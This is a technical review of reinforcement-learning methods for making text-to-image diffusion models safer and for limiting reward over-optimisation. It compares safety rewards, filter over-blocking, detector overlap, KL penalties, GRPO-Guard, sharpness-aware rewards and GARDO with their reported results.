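1. Before training, the program encodes five safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and three phrases that describe explicit sexual content. It averages each set, subtracts the unsafe average from the safe one and scales the result to length 1. This gives a fixed safe direction $v$.
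2. For each prompt with vector $z_T$, it computes $z_T\cdot v$. A negative result marks the prompt as unsafe.
3. If the prompt is unsafe, it shifts the vector towards safety and rescales it, with a strength $\alpha$ of 0.5:

$$z_T' = \frac{z_T + \alpha v}{\lVert z_T + \alpha v\rVert}$$

4. The reward for a picture with vector $z_I$ is $z_I\cdot z_T'$ for an unsafe prompt and the ordinary match $z_I\cdot z_T$ for any other.
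5. GRPO compares 16 pictures made from the same prompt and updates the generator.

The generator still receives the original prompt, and only the reward uses the shifted vector. The generator learns to respond to an unsafe prompt with an image that fits a safer version of that prompt.

Expanding the reward for an unsafe prompt shows that it is also a weighted sum:

$$z_I\cdot z_T' = \frac{z_I\cdot z_T + \alpha\, z_I\cdot v}{\lVert z_T + \alpha v\rVert}$$

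The denominator is the same for every picture of a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which picture wins. What remains is the match with the prompt plus half the match with the safe direction. Some invented but plausible values show how this differs from a pure penalty:

| Picture | Match with prompt | Match with safe direction | Penalty only | Steering, before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.30 | 0.250 |
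| Clothed | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.24 | 0.265 |
| Blank | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.060 |

Steering favours the clothed picture over the blank one that the penalty favours. If the steering strength $\alpha$ were below 0.4, the literal picture would score highest instead. The blank picture scores lower under steering because it matches the prompt poorly and doesn't look much like "a wholesome, PG-rated photo" either. Steering measures safety as resemblance to safe pictures, so a picture doesn't get the full safety score just for having no content.

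The formula in the paper shifts only prompts that step 2 marks as unsafe, but the pseudocode shifts every prompt. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the reward also pulled harmless prompts towards the safe phrases.

### SafeDiffusion-R1's results

Kumar and colleagues trained on about 1,900 prompts for nudity and more than 7,100 harmless prompts about objects, counts and positions. They report in their abstract that inappropriate images fell from 48.9% to 18.07% and nudity detections from 646 to 15, while the GenEval score rose from 42.08% to 47.83%. No single model achieved all three results. The 15 detections come from a variant that replaces the safe phrases with a single full stop, and that variant did much worse at reducing inappropriate images overall.

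| | Original model | Main model | Variant without safe phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity detections | 646 | 31 | 15 |
| – breasts, genitals and buttocks | 304 | 4 | 3 |
| – feet, bellies and armpits | 342 | 27 | 12 |
| Inappropriate images | 48.9% | 18.07% | 33.43% |
| FID on harmless captions | 37.35 | 52.28 | 48.50 |

The first four rows come from I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. NudeNet made the detections, and another classifier, Q16, checked for inappropriate content more broadly.

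More than half of the nudity detections for the original model are of feet, bellies and armpits. The main model and the variant have almost the same number of detections for body parts that most people would call explicit, with 4 for the main model and 3 for the variant. The variant's lower total comes almost entirely from showing fewer feet, bellies and armpits, which makes it safer only if showing those body parts is a safety problem. A reward based on the total number of detections would penalise images of people in sandals and swimwear.

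The improvement in the main model is still large, and it extends beyond nudity, the subject of the unsafe training prompts. The share of images that Q16 flagged fell from 46.3% to 17.33% on prompts about violence, and from 47.9% to 15.86% on prompts about self-harm. The variant without safe phrases didn't generalise nearly as well. On prompts about harassment, it was slightly worse than the original model, with 39.56% of images flagged compared with 37.5%.

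Nearly two-thirds of the GenEval gain came from the harmless training prompts, which closely resemble GenEval's own. These prompts were taken from Liu and colleagues' work on Flow-GRPO, and training on them was ordinary preference training with HPS v2 as the reward. When Kumar and colleagues trained on nudity prompts alone, the GenEval score was 44.12%. The harmless prompts mostly improved results on GenEval's two-object prompts, where accuracy was 39.65% originally, 43.94% after training without them, and 61.36% after training with them.

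The lower score is the better evidence about safety training. A rise of two points on 2,212 images could be chance, but there is no sign of a loss in prompt alignment. The higher score shows that extra training on harmless prompts can more than make up for any such loss. Kumar and colleagues don't report a run with the same harmless prompts and no safety term, which would show whether safety training caused a loss.

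On captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, FID worsened from 37.35 to 52.28, while several methods that edit the model directly stayed below 41. Kumar and colleagues attribute the increase to training on generated pictures, which differ from COCO's photographs, and think it reflects a change in style more than a drop in quality. They may well be right, since HPS v2 is known to make pictures more colourful and less photographic. But that change is still a loss for users who want photographs, and the only evidence that quality didn't drop is a selection of example pictures.

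The method is also sensitive to the choice of phrases. With a larger and more varied set of anchors, written by ChatGPT, the GenEval score collapsed to 10.8%. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to hard anchor constraints but don't investigate further. A designer who uses a penalty at least knows what is being penalised, whereas here a few extra harmless-sounding phrases can apparently make the safe direction damage fidelity.

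### A small controller for a frozen generator

Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, limit the damage to fidelity by leaving the generator's weights unchanged. They train a separate policy network, with fewer than a million parameters, that monitors the image as it forms and adjusts the generation process when the image starts to look unsafe. They tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0.

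On the two older models, the policy acts at every fifth of the 50 denoising steps. A small probe estimates from the half-finished picture how unsafe the result will be. The policy receives this estimate and some summary statistics, then picks a strength $a_t$ between 0 and 1. The sampler changes the noise prediction accordingly:

$$\tilde\epsilon_t = \epsilon_t - 3\,a_t\,d_t$$

The correction $d_t$ comes from comparing the effects of the user's prompt and a prompt for unsafe content on the prediction. Where both prompts push the prediction in the same direction, $d_t$ equals the smaller push, and elsewhere it is zero. When $a_t = 0$, the original generator runs unchanged.

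The policy's reward has two parts. After each action it receives

$$r_t = \lambda_t\,(s_{\text{before}} - s_{\text{after}}) - 0.001\,a_t^2 - 0.05\,\lVert z_t - z_t^{\text{base}}\rVert^2$$

where $s$ is the probe's estimate of how unsafe the picture is, $z_t$ is the latent after the action, and $z_t^{\text{base}}$ is the latent that the unmodified generator would have produced. The weight $\lambda_t$ grows from 0.1 to 1 as the picture takes shape, because later estimates are more reliable. When the picture is finished, the policy also receives

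$$r_{\text{final}} = A - U + 0.5\,C$$

with $A$ the LAION aesthetic score, $U$ the unsafe score of the finished picture and $C$ its CLIP score.

How much each term matters depends on the range of its scores as well as its coefficient. The aesthetic score runs from about 1 to 10, the unsafe score from 0 to 1, and CLIP scores in Han and Lee's tests are around 0.3. If the scores aren't rescaled, one extra aesthetic point raises the reward as much as replacing a clearly unsafe picture with a clearly safe one. The prompt term would have very little influence, since a fall in the CLIP score from 0.33 to 0.30 lowers the reward by only 0.015.

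Han and Lee credit the aesthetic term and the penalty for intervening with preserving quality. But the intervention penalty is at most 0.001 per action, which seems too small to restrain the policy much. The penalty for moving away from the original latent is more likely to restrain it, because it sums squared differences over thousands of numbers.

The growing weight $\lambda_t$ also creates a possible loophole. Removing unsafe content late earns up to ten times as much as removing it early, so the policy has an incentive to wait. Waiting could harm the picture, because the late steps can no longer change its layout. The unsafe score in the final reward doesn't correct this, because it is the same no matter when the content disappears.

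The policy roughly halved the share of unsafe images on 647 held-out prompts, at a moderate cost in quality:

| | Unsafe images, training detectors | Unsafe images, Q16 | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 41% → 21% | 43% → 20% | 14.43 → 15.76 | 0.33 → 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 42% → 19% | 44% → 18% | 14.12 → 16.54 | 0.34 → 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 44% → 23% | 45% → 22% | 13.97 → 16.31 | 0.32 → 0.30 |

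SAFREE, an existing method that needs no training, also reached 21% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with an FID of 17.12. So on ordinary unsafe prompts, the learned policy is only slightly safer than SAFREE, and its main advantage is that it damages fidelity less.

Some of the remaining damage comes from saving computation. In Han and Lee's published setting for Stable Diffusion 3.0, the policy acts at every fourth step. Acting at every third step gave 17% unsafe images and an FID of 14.48, which is better on both measures and close to the original model's quality. It takes 1.42 seconds per picture instead of 1.15, so the published setting's only advantage is speed.

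Han and Lee also removed parts of the method one at a time on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Version | Unsafe images | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 19% | 15.76 | 0.31 |
| No final reward | 22% | 18.43 | 0.27 |
| No step-by-step reward | 31% | 15.92 | 0.29 |
| Correction applied without the filter on agreement | 23% | 17.84 | 0.27 |

(The full method has 19% unsafe images here and 21% in the main comparison, without an explanation. Differences of two or three points in this column therefore mean little.)

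Without the final reward, FID and the CLIP score got clearly worse, as one would expect when nothing rewards a good picture. But the pictures didn't collapse as they did in Kumar and colleagues' penalty-only run. The generator was frozen, the correction had a maximum size, and the penalty for departing from the original latent was still in place. Limits on what the policy can do seem to protect the picture even when the reward is poor. The experiment removed all three final terms together, so it doesn't show whether the aesthetic or the prompt term contributed more. The combined rewards in Hong and colleagues' experiments suggest that each term helps only against the faults it penalises.

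### Testing on harmless prompts

FID and the CLIP score can miss much of the damage that safety methods do to images generated from harmless prompts. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues tested eight existing safety methods and one of their own on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026). None of these methods uses a reinforcement learning reward, but the same measurement problem applies to methods that do. Their main test, TIFA, has about 4,000 prompts and 25,000 questions about details such as objects, colours and counts. A vision-language model answers the questions from the generated images, and the score is the percentage it gets right.

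| Method | TIFA | CLIP score | FID | Nudity on unsafe test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.3 | 26.5 | 17.23 | 67.6% |
| SAGE (Yousaf and colleagues) | 75.4 | 26.4 | 15.93 | 1.2% |
| RECE | 74.8 | 26.0 | 17.51 | 18.1% |
| DES | 71.6 | 25.5 | 16.23 | 1.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 23.9 | 20.67 | 0.4% |
| Safe-CLIP | 60.1 | 22.3 | 33.40 | 38.1% |

DES lowered the model's TIFA score by nearly five points overall and by 13 points on questions about food, so training against nudity evidently made the model worse at drawing food. The usual measures showed almost no side effects, since FID improved and the CLIP score fell by only one point.

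Yousaf and colleagues trace this to the text encoder, which DES and several of the other methods retrain. They measure how widely the vectors $z_i$ of $B$ harmless prompts are spread around their mean $\bar z$:

$$\text{spread} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert z_i-\bar z\rVert^2$$

If the spread shrinks, the image network has more difficulty distinguishing different prompts. DES reduced the spread to 80% of its original value overall and to 68% for food, and the categories that shrank most also lost the most accuracy (correlation −0.86). SAGE adds one term to DES training that penalises any reduction in spread and another that keeps similar prompts close together. With these terms, TIFA recovered to 75.4 and safety barely changed.

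That recovery is good evidence that most of the damage was avoidable. SAGE is better than RECE and Safe-CLIP on both TIFA and nudity. Only DES and AdvUnlearn are safer, by less than a percentage point, and their TIFA scores are 4 and 12 points lower.

The explanation may not apply to the rewards above, because neither method changes the text encoder. Kumar and colleagues retrain the image network, and Han and Lee retrain no part of the generator. The warning about measurement still applies. Han and Lee measure quality with FID, the CLIP score and LPIPS, which would not show that a model had lost the ability to draw the right number of objects. Kumar and colleagues did use a detailed test, but mostly on a model trained on similar prompts.

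FID and prompt alignment can move in opposite directions. With DES, FID improved while the model got worse at following prompts, whereas with SafeDiffusion-R1, FID got worse while the GenEval score for prompt alignment improved. A claim that safety training "preserves quality" therefore needs separate evidence on FID and prompt alignment.

Most of this evidence comes from old models. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) covers newer ones, including Qwen-Image, Z-Image-Turbo and two versions of Flux, though it studies a correction applied during generation, not a reward. Strengthening the correction made Flux1-Schnell gradually safer with little loss of prompt alignment on 300 safe prompts. Z-Image became much safer but lost alignment faster. The trade-off between safety and fidelity thus depends on the model, and a strength or weight that worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is only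 a starting point for a newer generator.

### Over-blocking

Some commercial systems also return a blank picture when a filter reacts to a harmless prompt. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using 1,800 harmless prompts that sound risky, such as one for a Minecraft tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks, and a matching set of harmful ones. It counted an error message or a fully masked picture as a refusal.

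| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with its filter | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL-E 3 through its programming interface | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL-E 3 on the web | 51.7% | 82.5% |

Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model tended to refuse, so their refusal rates are higher than ordinary users would see. Across systems and types of content, safety and over-blocking rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.898. They call this a fundamental trade-off.

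The table supports the weaker conclusion that Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro were well short of the frontier, because DALL-E 3, through its programming interface, refused fewer harmless prompts than either and handled more of the harmful ones safely. In some cases the filters even refused a larger share of the harmless prompts than of the harmful ones. For illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts and 58.4% of the harmful ones, so it was probably reacting to particular words or objects rather than to the meaning of the request.

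These results are for whole systems with filters, and Cheng and colleagues deliberately left out fine-tuned safety methods. A safety reward can cause a similar problem that is harder to notice. When a system refuses a prompt, the user can see the refusal and complain or try another system. A generator trained like the one in the swimsuit experiment instead returns a good picture of something slightly different, which a count of refusals would miss. A test for this would need harmless prompts close to the forbidden subject, such as beaches, breastfeeding, classical sculpture or surgery, because general prompts about dogs and benches are too far from it to reveal the problem. It would also need people to judge whether each picture matches its prompt.

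### Training and testing with the same detector

When a safety detector is used in training, safety also needs to be measured in a way that was kept out of training. If the original model makes 100 unsafe images and the detector recognises 90 of them, training could reduce the detector's count to zero by making all the images safe, or by replacing the 90 with more unsafe images that the detector misses. The reported result would be the same, but in the second case users would be no safer.

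Han and Lee's main results carry this risk because the same score, which combines NudeNet with OpenAI's moderation service, both trained the policy and defines an unsafe image. They therefore repeated the test with Q16, which was not used in training. The table of their results shows reductions of about the same size. If the policy had mainly learned to exploit blind spots in the training detectors, Q16 should have found many more unsafe images than those detectors did, unless it has the same blind spots.

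Han and Lee acknowledge a related limit. The probe learned from the two training detectors, so it can miss unsafe content that those detectors don't cover. The CLIP score is also both part of the reward and one of their measures of quality. FID isn't part of the reward, so it is the more independent measure of the two.

In SafeDiffusion-R1, the reward and the evaluation overlap less directly. The reward uses HPS v2, while the evaluation uses NudeNet and Q16. But HPS v2 and Q16 are both built on CLIP, so they may share some errors, and the drop in inappropriate images from 48.9% to 18.07% was measured only with Q16. The nudity result is more reliable because NudeNet is a different kind of network, trained to locate body parts.

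A second detector is easy to add and worth using, but every detector differs in what it counts as unsafe. NudeNet, for example, counts feet. People could check a random sample of the images that the detectors passed to find unsafe ones that all of them missed. They could also check a sample of the flagged images to see how many were flagged only for a bare foot.

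## Limiting over-optimisation while keeping the reward fixed

A second detector can show that a generator has exploited its reward, but it doesn't prevent the exploitation. Hong and colleagues addressed this by changing the reward, adding ArtifactReward. Other researchers have kept the reward and changed how the generator learns from it. Each of their methods reflects a view of what causes over-optimisation, and the experiments test that view as well as the method.

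### Stopping early

Image quality often rises before it falls during fine-tuning, so a developer can keep the version from the peak. Black and colleagues did this by eye, picking the last version of each model before its pictures deteriorated. Stopping early works with any reward, and a person looking at the pictures can notice faults that no scorer measures.

However, someone has to keep inspecting pictures during training to decide when to stop, and Zhang and colleagues object that this doesn't scale. A single stopping point also has to work for every prompt. In Black and colleagues' test with four prompts, the aesthetic score fell early for "four wolves in the park" but not for the others. Stopping early enough for that prompt would have cut short the training on the other three.

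### A penalty for leaving the original model

A KL penalty lets training continue but makes it costly for the generator to move away from the original model. Fan, Watkins and colleagues, in *DPOK*, added one in 2023 when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward. Their method maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\, r(x_0,c) - \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\big)\right]$$

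where $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the original model and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the weights of the reward and the penalty. Ideally, the penalty would compare only the finished images of the two models, but nobody can compute that divergence directly. Fan and colleagues proved that the sum over the denoising steps is always at least as large, so keeping the sum small also keeps the finished images close to the original model's. The sum can overcharge, because a model that reaches the same pictures by different noisy paths still pays. Each term is easy to compute. For two bell curves of equal width, it is the squared distance between their centres divided by $2\sigma_t^2$.

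Fan and colleagues give little evidence that the penalty itself helps. They compared training with and without it on only one prompt, "a green colored rabbit", using 50 images from each model. The penalised model scored well on both ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor, while the unpenalised model sometimes produced over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. In a larger test on 183 varied prompts, training with the penalty raised the ImageReward score from 0.13 to 0.58 and barely changed the aesthetic score (from 5.31 to 5.35), but there was no unpenalised run for comparison. Eight people also rated images from reinforcement learning and from a simpler supervised method, but both methods used a penalty.

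Black and colleagues used no penalty and still scored higher than DPOK on DPOK's four main prompts. They cited Gao and colleagues' finding that in language models the penalty works much like early stopping. If this were also true of image generators, models that reached the same training reward would produce equally good pictures with or without the penalty.

Liu and colleagues trained an image generator with and without a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from its starting point. Both versions reached 0.95 on GenEval, but the DeQA image-quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it. They conclude that the penalty is not equivalent to early stopping, although training with it takes longer to reach the same reward. The comparison is fairest if the unpenalised model had only just reached 0.95, since any further training could damage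 its pictures without raising its score.

The two studies may disagree because they use different kinds of reward. GenEval's checks give full marks to any picture with the right objects in the right places, even if it is blurred. Under the exponential formula for the best penalised model, pictures with equal scores keep their original odds relative to each other, so the generator should favour ordinary-looking pictures among those that pass. Stopping early does not have this effect. Preference models rarely give two pictures exactly the same score, so with them the penalty has to counteract the reward and its advantage is less clear.

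The weight of the penalty also matters. *PRDP* (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the aesthetic predictor for 250 rounds of 512 images. A large weight improved the pictures while keeping them faithful to their prompts, but with a weight of 0.1 the model over-optimised as DDPO did.

KL penalties were still in use in 2026. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) applies GRPO to discrete flow models, which build a picture from a fixed set of codes. Its runs with and without a penalty both reached 0.93 on GenEval after 3,300 steps, so the penalty did not slow training in this case, and it improved most of the other scores. *Flow-DPPO* limits how far each update can move the model and still adds a penalty, because many small updates can together move it far from the original. Neither the penalty nor the limit fully prevents reward hacking. Liu and colleagues still saw it occasionally on certain prompts, and they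 measured quality only with automatic scorers.

### Scoring every denoising step

Zhang and colleagues looked for the fault in the training algorithm. DDPO gives all 50 denoising steps the score of the finished picture, and they suspected that this makes the generator overfit that score. Their method, TDPO, gives each step a reward of its own. A small network called a critic looks at the half-finished picture $x_t$ and predicts the final score, $\hat r_\phi(x_t,c)$. The step's reward is the difference between the actual score and the prediction:

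$$r(x_0,c) - \hat r_\phi(x_t,c)$$

In TDPO, if the critic predicts an aesthetic score of 5.8 and the finished picture gets 6.3, the denoising step receives 0.5. TDPO also updates the generator separately for each step, which gives 100 updates per round of 256 images, compared with two in the standard DDPO code.

A second version, TDPO-R, resets the critic's active neurons, those with nonzero output, every 10 rounds. Earlier research on reinforcement learning had recommended resetting dormant neurons, which output nothing, but here that made over-optimisation worse. Resetting every neuron also made it worse, though less so, while resetting only the active ones reduced it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that active neurons overfit to early training and dormant ones limit over-optimisation. The experiments support resetting active neurons more strongly than they support this explanation.

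Zhang and colleagues measured over-optimisation by training on one reward and plotting a second reward against it. They paired the aesthetic predictor with ImageReward, HPS v2 with PickScore, and PickScore with HPS v2. This compares methods at the same training reward, so a method can't look safer merely because it learns more slowly. TDPO and TDPO-R kept higher scores on the second reward than DDPO and AlignProp, which backpropagates the reward as DRaFT does. The advantage held on eight animals that were not in the training prompts.

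The pictures also differed, even when all the models had aesthetic scores of about 7. AlignProp produced paintings in one style. DDPO produced photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for the prompts "shark" and "fish". The new methods produced both paintings and photographs.

More frequent updates don't explain the result, because DDPO learned faster but over-optimised more when Zhang and colleagues gave it 100 updates per round. The per-step rewards therefore seem to help. However, TDPO still optimises the same flawed score, because subtracting a prediction that depends only on the current state leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, a standard result in reinforcement learning. Any benefit must come from how training proceeds, not from a different objective.

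Both versions also reached a given reward with fewer images than DDPO, so the main drawback is having to train the critic. The resets worked better than a KL penalty in the cross-reward test, but such a comparison depends heavily on the penalty's weight. All the measurements came from other scorers, with no human raters. PickScore and HPS v2 are both built on CLIP, so the tests that pair them could miss a fault that CLIP does not detect.

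### Clipping that fails in one direction

*GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) traces over-optimisation to a different part of the algorithm, the clipping of importance weights. Clipping should limit updates both towards steps that led to good pictures and away from steps that led to bad ones, but the paper shows that in flow models the limit on updates towards good steps hardly ever takes effect.

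Suppose an update moves the centre of a step's bell curve by $\Delta$. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the step's noise and $\epsilon$ is the random noise the sampler drew, the logarithm of the importance weight is

$$\log\rho_t = -\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{2s^2} - \frac{\Delta\cdot\epsilon}{s}$$

The second term averages zero, but the first is always negative, so the weight tends to fall below 1 whichever way the centre moves.

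This matters most if the software averages the logarithm over all the numbers in a latent, because averaging cancels most of the random term but none of the negative one. For a latent of 16,384 numbers and an update that moves each of them by 3% of the noise's standard deviation, the logarithm averages −0.00045, with a spread of about 0.00023. With clipping limits of 0.0001 on either side, about 93% of weights fall below the lower limit and only 1% rise above the upper one. Clipping therefore stops most of the updates that make bad-scoring steps less likely, but almost none of those that make good-scoring steps more likely.

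Wang and colleagues measured this in Flow-GRPO, where no weights at all exceeded the upper limit. Their remedy, GRPO-Guard, adds the missing amount back and rescales the result so that the same limits suit every denoising step:

$$\log\hat\rho_t = s\left(\log\rho_t + \frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{2s^2}\right) = -\Delta\cdot\epsilon$$

It also reweights the steps. In Flow-GRPO, the size of the gradients varied about 20-fold between steps, and GRPO-Guard reduced this to about 2.5-fold.

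The tests of the method used no KL penalty. The quality score in the table is the average of HPS v2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, with the original model set to 1. DanceGRPO is closely related to Flow-GRPO.

| Model and training reward | Steps | Training reward, standard → GRPO-Guard | Quality score, standard → GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 1,860 | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.84 → 0.89 |
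| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text | 480 | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 1,020 | 23.1 → 23.3 | 1.16 → 1.20 |
| Flux.1-dev with DanceGRPO, GenEval | 1,260 | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.88 → 1.02 |
| Flux.1-dev with DanceGRPO, text | 540 | 0.90 → 0.89 | 0.96 → 1.02 |

GRPO-Guard matched the standard method's training reward in the same number of steps and kept more quality in every case. On GenEval with Stable Diffusion, quality still ended 11% below the original model's. GRPO-Guard used a lower learning rate than the standard method (0.0001 against 0.0003 on Stable Diffusion), which may account for some of the improvement.

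People also compared 100 pairs of pictures for the GenEval and text tasks, and clearly preferred GRPO-Guard's image quality to the standard method's. They did not compare GRPO-Guard with the original model. The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* also compares the method with a KL penalty of 0.04 on the text task. The penalty slowed Flow-GRPO considerably, and adding GRPO-Guard to the penalised run gave better quality than the penalty alone.

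Biased clipping can make over-optimisation worse, but it can't be the cause in every case. As *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out, a trainer that uses each batch for only one update has importance weights of exactly 1, so clipping has no effect. DRaFT uses no importance weights and still over-optimises. Wang and colleagues accept that their method can't remove hacking that comes from the limits of the reward model.

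### Narrow peaks in the reward

Reinforcement learning has to come across an exploit by chance. DRaFT and AlignProp don't, because they use the gradient of the reward, which backpropagation computes to show how every pixel should change to raise the score.

A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values. Suppose the score is equally sensitive to all of them. If every value changes slightly in a random direction, most of the effects on the score cancel out. Changes of the same size that each raise the score add up, and the total gain is typically about 890 times as large, the square root of the number of values. A real generator can't set each pixel independently, so the advantage of choosing each direction is smaller. Zhang and colleagues agree that reinforcement learning is less prone to over-optimisation than backpropagation but needs more images.

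Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare such exploits to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to a picture make a classifier give the wrong label. They argue that a high score is less trustworthy if a slight change to the picture would sharply lower it. Their method, published in 2026, replaces the score with the lowest score among nearby pictures:

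$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho} r(x+\delta) \approx r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\lVert\nabla r(x)\rVert}\right)$$

In this formula $\rho$ is the size of the permitted change, which Kim and Sim set to 0.01. A picture on a narrow peak of the reward loses much of its score, while one on a broad hill loses little. In practice, each training step works as follows:

1. The generator makes a picture, and backpropagation finds the direction in which its score rises.
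2. The program moves the picture slightly in the opposite direction.
3. It also shifts the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the score.
4. It computes the training gradient with both changes in place and applies that gradient to the original weights.

Neither the generator nor the reward model needs redesigning, but each update requires at least one extra round of backpropagation. The reward must also have a usable gradient.

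To support their explanation, Kim and Sim tracked the sharpness of HPS v2 while they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on it. Greater sharpness was correlated with lower PickScore (−0.80) and lower ImageReward (−0.67). These correlations fit their explanation but don't establish it, since any two quantities that drift steadily during training will be correlated.

The results are stronger on the older model. The table shows two of the comparisons on the HPS v2 test prompts, with HPS v2 as the training reward. The ReFL method also follows the gradient of the reward.

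| Model | HPS v2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| – with AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| – with AlignProp and smoothing | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, original | 30.48 | 22.40 | 1.123 |
| – with ReFL | 31.22 | 22.37 | 1.151 |
| – with ReFL and smoothing | 31.43 | 22.41 | 1.168 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, AlignProp alone raised the training reward but lowered PickScore, a typical sign of reward hacking. Adding smoothing reversed the drop in PickScore and raised the training reward by another seven points, so it evidently made training more effective as well as blocking exploits. On Stable Diffusion 3, smoothing brought PickScore back only to the original model's level.

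Seventeen people compared pictures from two newer models, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3, trained with and without smoothing. They preferred the look of the pictures from models trained with smoothing in 57% to 65% of comparisons, and judged them a better match for the prompt in 57% to 68%. Kim and Sim describe this as supporting evidence because the study was too small for firm conclusions.

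Smoothing removes only errors that a small change to the picture would undo. It is unlikely to correct HPS v2's tendency to favour vivid colours, because a slightly less vivid version of a garish picture would probably score almost as well. Clark and colleagues' attempt to use dropout on the reward network may have failed for a similar reason.

### Penalising only suspicious images

A KL penalty restrains good changes along with bad ones. GARDO, the method of He and colleagues, tries to apply it only where the training reward looks unreliable. It works with GRPO and does the following in each round:

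1. The generator makes 24 pictures for each prompt, and the training reward scores them.
2. The LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward score the same pictures. These scores don't enter the reward.
3. For each scorer, the program computes a picture's win rate, the share of other pictures in the batch that it beats. A picture's uncertainty is its win rate on the training reward minus its average win rate on the other two scorers.
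4. The KL penalty applies only to the most uncertain pictures, initially the top 10%. This share rises or falls slightly as the average uncertainty changes.
5. If a picture's advantage is positive, the program multiplies it by the distance to the most similar picture in the group, as measured by DINOv3, an image-recognition network.

Suppose a picture of a shop sign beats 90% of the batch on correct lettering but 30% on aesthetics and 20% on ImageReward. Its uncertainty is $0.90 - 0.25 = 0.65$, so it would probably be penalised. A picture with win rates of 80%, 80% and 70% has an uncertainty of 0.05 and would not be penalised.

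The last step in the list discourages near-duplicates by giving a high-scoring picture almost no credit if it closely resembles another. This step applies only to positive advantages, so the generator isn't rewarded for pictures that are unusual but bad.

GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current generator whenever the divergence passes a threshold, or after 100 training steps at most. This keeps the penalty from holding the generator back as it improves, but it also removes any fixed limit on how far the generator can move. If a penalty of strength $b$ applied to every picture and training reached the optimum before each reset, two rounds would multiply the original probabilities by $e^{2r/b}$, the same as one round with half the penalty. In the earlier example with three kinds of image, $b = 0.25$ gave nearly the best true value, 0.78. A second round from a new reference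 model would lower it to about −0.50. GARDO resets long before training reaches the optimum, but over a long run it has to limit over-optimisation mainly by choosing the right pictures to penalise.

He and colleagues tested GARDO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The rows marked with an asterisk and GARDO's own results can be compared on HPS v3, which was not used in any part of the training. The diversity score is the average distance between images generated for the same prompt.

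| Method | Text task: reward | HPS v3 | Diversity | GenEval task: reward | HPS v3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, no penalty* | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GRPO, KL penalty of 0.01* | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity step | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.89 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
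| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

\* Without dividing advantages by the standard deviation.

All the runs lasted 600 steps on the text task and 2,000 on GenEval. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation helped a little, as one would expect if that division magnifies meaningless differences between similar scores. The ordinary KL penalty preserved quality best but made learning much slower. GARDO learned almost as fast as training without a penalty and lost far less quality. On GenEval it still finished below the original model's HPS v3 score, so it reduced hacking without eliminating it. When He and colleagues continued the text run to 1,400 steps, the reward rose to 0.96 and HPS v3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51.

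Removing the diversity step lowered HPS v3 on both tasks, so the step seems to help with more than diversity. The table reports results for selective penalties and resets only in combination, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

He and colleagues tested whether an ordinary penalty would catch up with GARDO given more training, using DiffusionNFT, the algorithm that works without step probabilities. After 1,200 steps with a penalty of 0.04, that run reached 0.90 on GenEval and 10.04 on HPS v3. GARDO reached 0.95 and 12.17 in 400 steps, so its advantage there was more than speed. GARDO did less well on diversity, which fell from 21.84 in the original model to 14.57, only slightly better than with the ordinary penalty.

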